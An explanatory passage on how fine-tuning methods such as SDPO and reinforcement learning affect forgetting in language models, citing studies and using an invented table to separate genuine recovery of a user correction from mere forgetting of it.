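SDPO can train on answers that the model has just produced. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for why this helps preserve other abilities. They taught a small Qwen model mathematics, science and tool use, either by imitating answers from elsewhere or by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own successful answers more probable. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on unrelated benchmarks.

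How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved:

shift = average over new-task questions of the sum over answers of P(before) × ln(P(before) ÷ P(after))

A curve based on this shift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network, where the size of the weight changes explained far less.

The image network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, it starts with 50% on "4", 10% on "8" and 40% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning can raise the two even answers in proportion, to 83% and 17%. A teacher who labels every even digit "8" would force a much larger move. The proof in the paper measures distance by averaging over the new answers, which gives

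keeping the proportions: ln(1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.51

always answering "8": ln(1 ÷ 0.1) = 2.30

When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the smallest shift, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The algorithm therefore mattered less than the distance between the model's old and new answers. Penalizing wrong answers made little difference, whether they came from the model or from elsewhere.

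A result from Kleine Buening and colleagues fits this account. They trained Qwen3-4B on conversations in which older OpenAI models had written the answers. Imitating those answers cut its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas training with SDPO on the same conversations raised it to 46.1. SDPO takes its target from the model's own probabilities, even when another model wrote the answer. But users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, so the model trained by imitation was also copying poor answers.

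A small shift doesn't guarantee that a correction stays within its scope. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting only on general benchmarks, and they don't know why a larger shift causes more forgetting or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

### Telling recovery from forgetting

A model that stops overapplying a correction may have learned where the correction applies, or it may just be forgetting the correction. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model both on questions the correction covers and on questions it doesn't. In the invented example below, the correction is to answer Python coding questions with only code.

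| Round | Feedback used for training | Adherence where the correction applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Only code, please" | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | The same again | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | Complaints about code-only answers to general questions | 80% | 16% |
| 4 | A request for formal emails | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | The same request about emails | 76% | 15% |

In round 3, the unwanted change falls from 60% to 16%, while the model follows the correction as often as in round 2, so the recovery is real. The model's answers to the general questions were also good before round 1, so its performance on them is U-shaped.

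In round 4 the unwanted change halves again, but adherence halves too. The model is forgetting the correction and is no better at distinguishing where it applies, so the lower figure in the last column isn't further progress. By round 5 adherence has mostly returned even though nobody repeated the correction, so the loss was temporary, as in a stability gap.

The ratio between the columns is only a rough guide, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that behaviour inside a trained field doesn't change in exact proportion to behaviour outside it. Comparing rounds with equal adherence, such as 2 and 3, is more reliable.

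Even if adherence had stayed at 40%, the model might still have retained what it learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other rules in the text they produced, but they could still use them to interpret text that contained them. They lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

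The time before a behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time before the model lost the underlying knowledge was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would last ten times as long and the knowledge a hundred times as long. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to reason in Greek kept almost everything they seemed to forget.

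A simple test is to teach the model the same correction again. If a few repetitions of "only code, please" restore adherence much faster than the original training produced it, the model had probably kept most of what it had learned. Kleine Buening and colleagues could run this test by switching their simulated user's preference back and counting the interactions the model needs to readapt.

Protecting old behaviour can also distort the comparison. *CapTrack* (2026) found that stronger restraints on training preserved more old abilities but consistently reduced what models learned. Low figures in both columns may therefore mean that the model barely learned the correction. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that an alternative, replaying pretraining data, greatly reduced forgetting, within limits set by the model's capacity. For corrections, developers would need to replay questions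 from both columns, because replaying only the coding questions would protect the correction but not the limits on where it applies.
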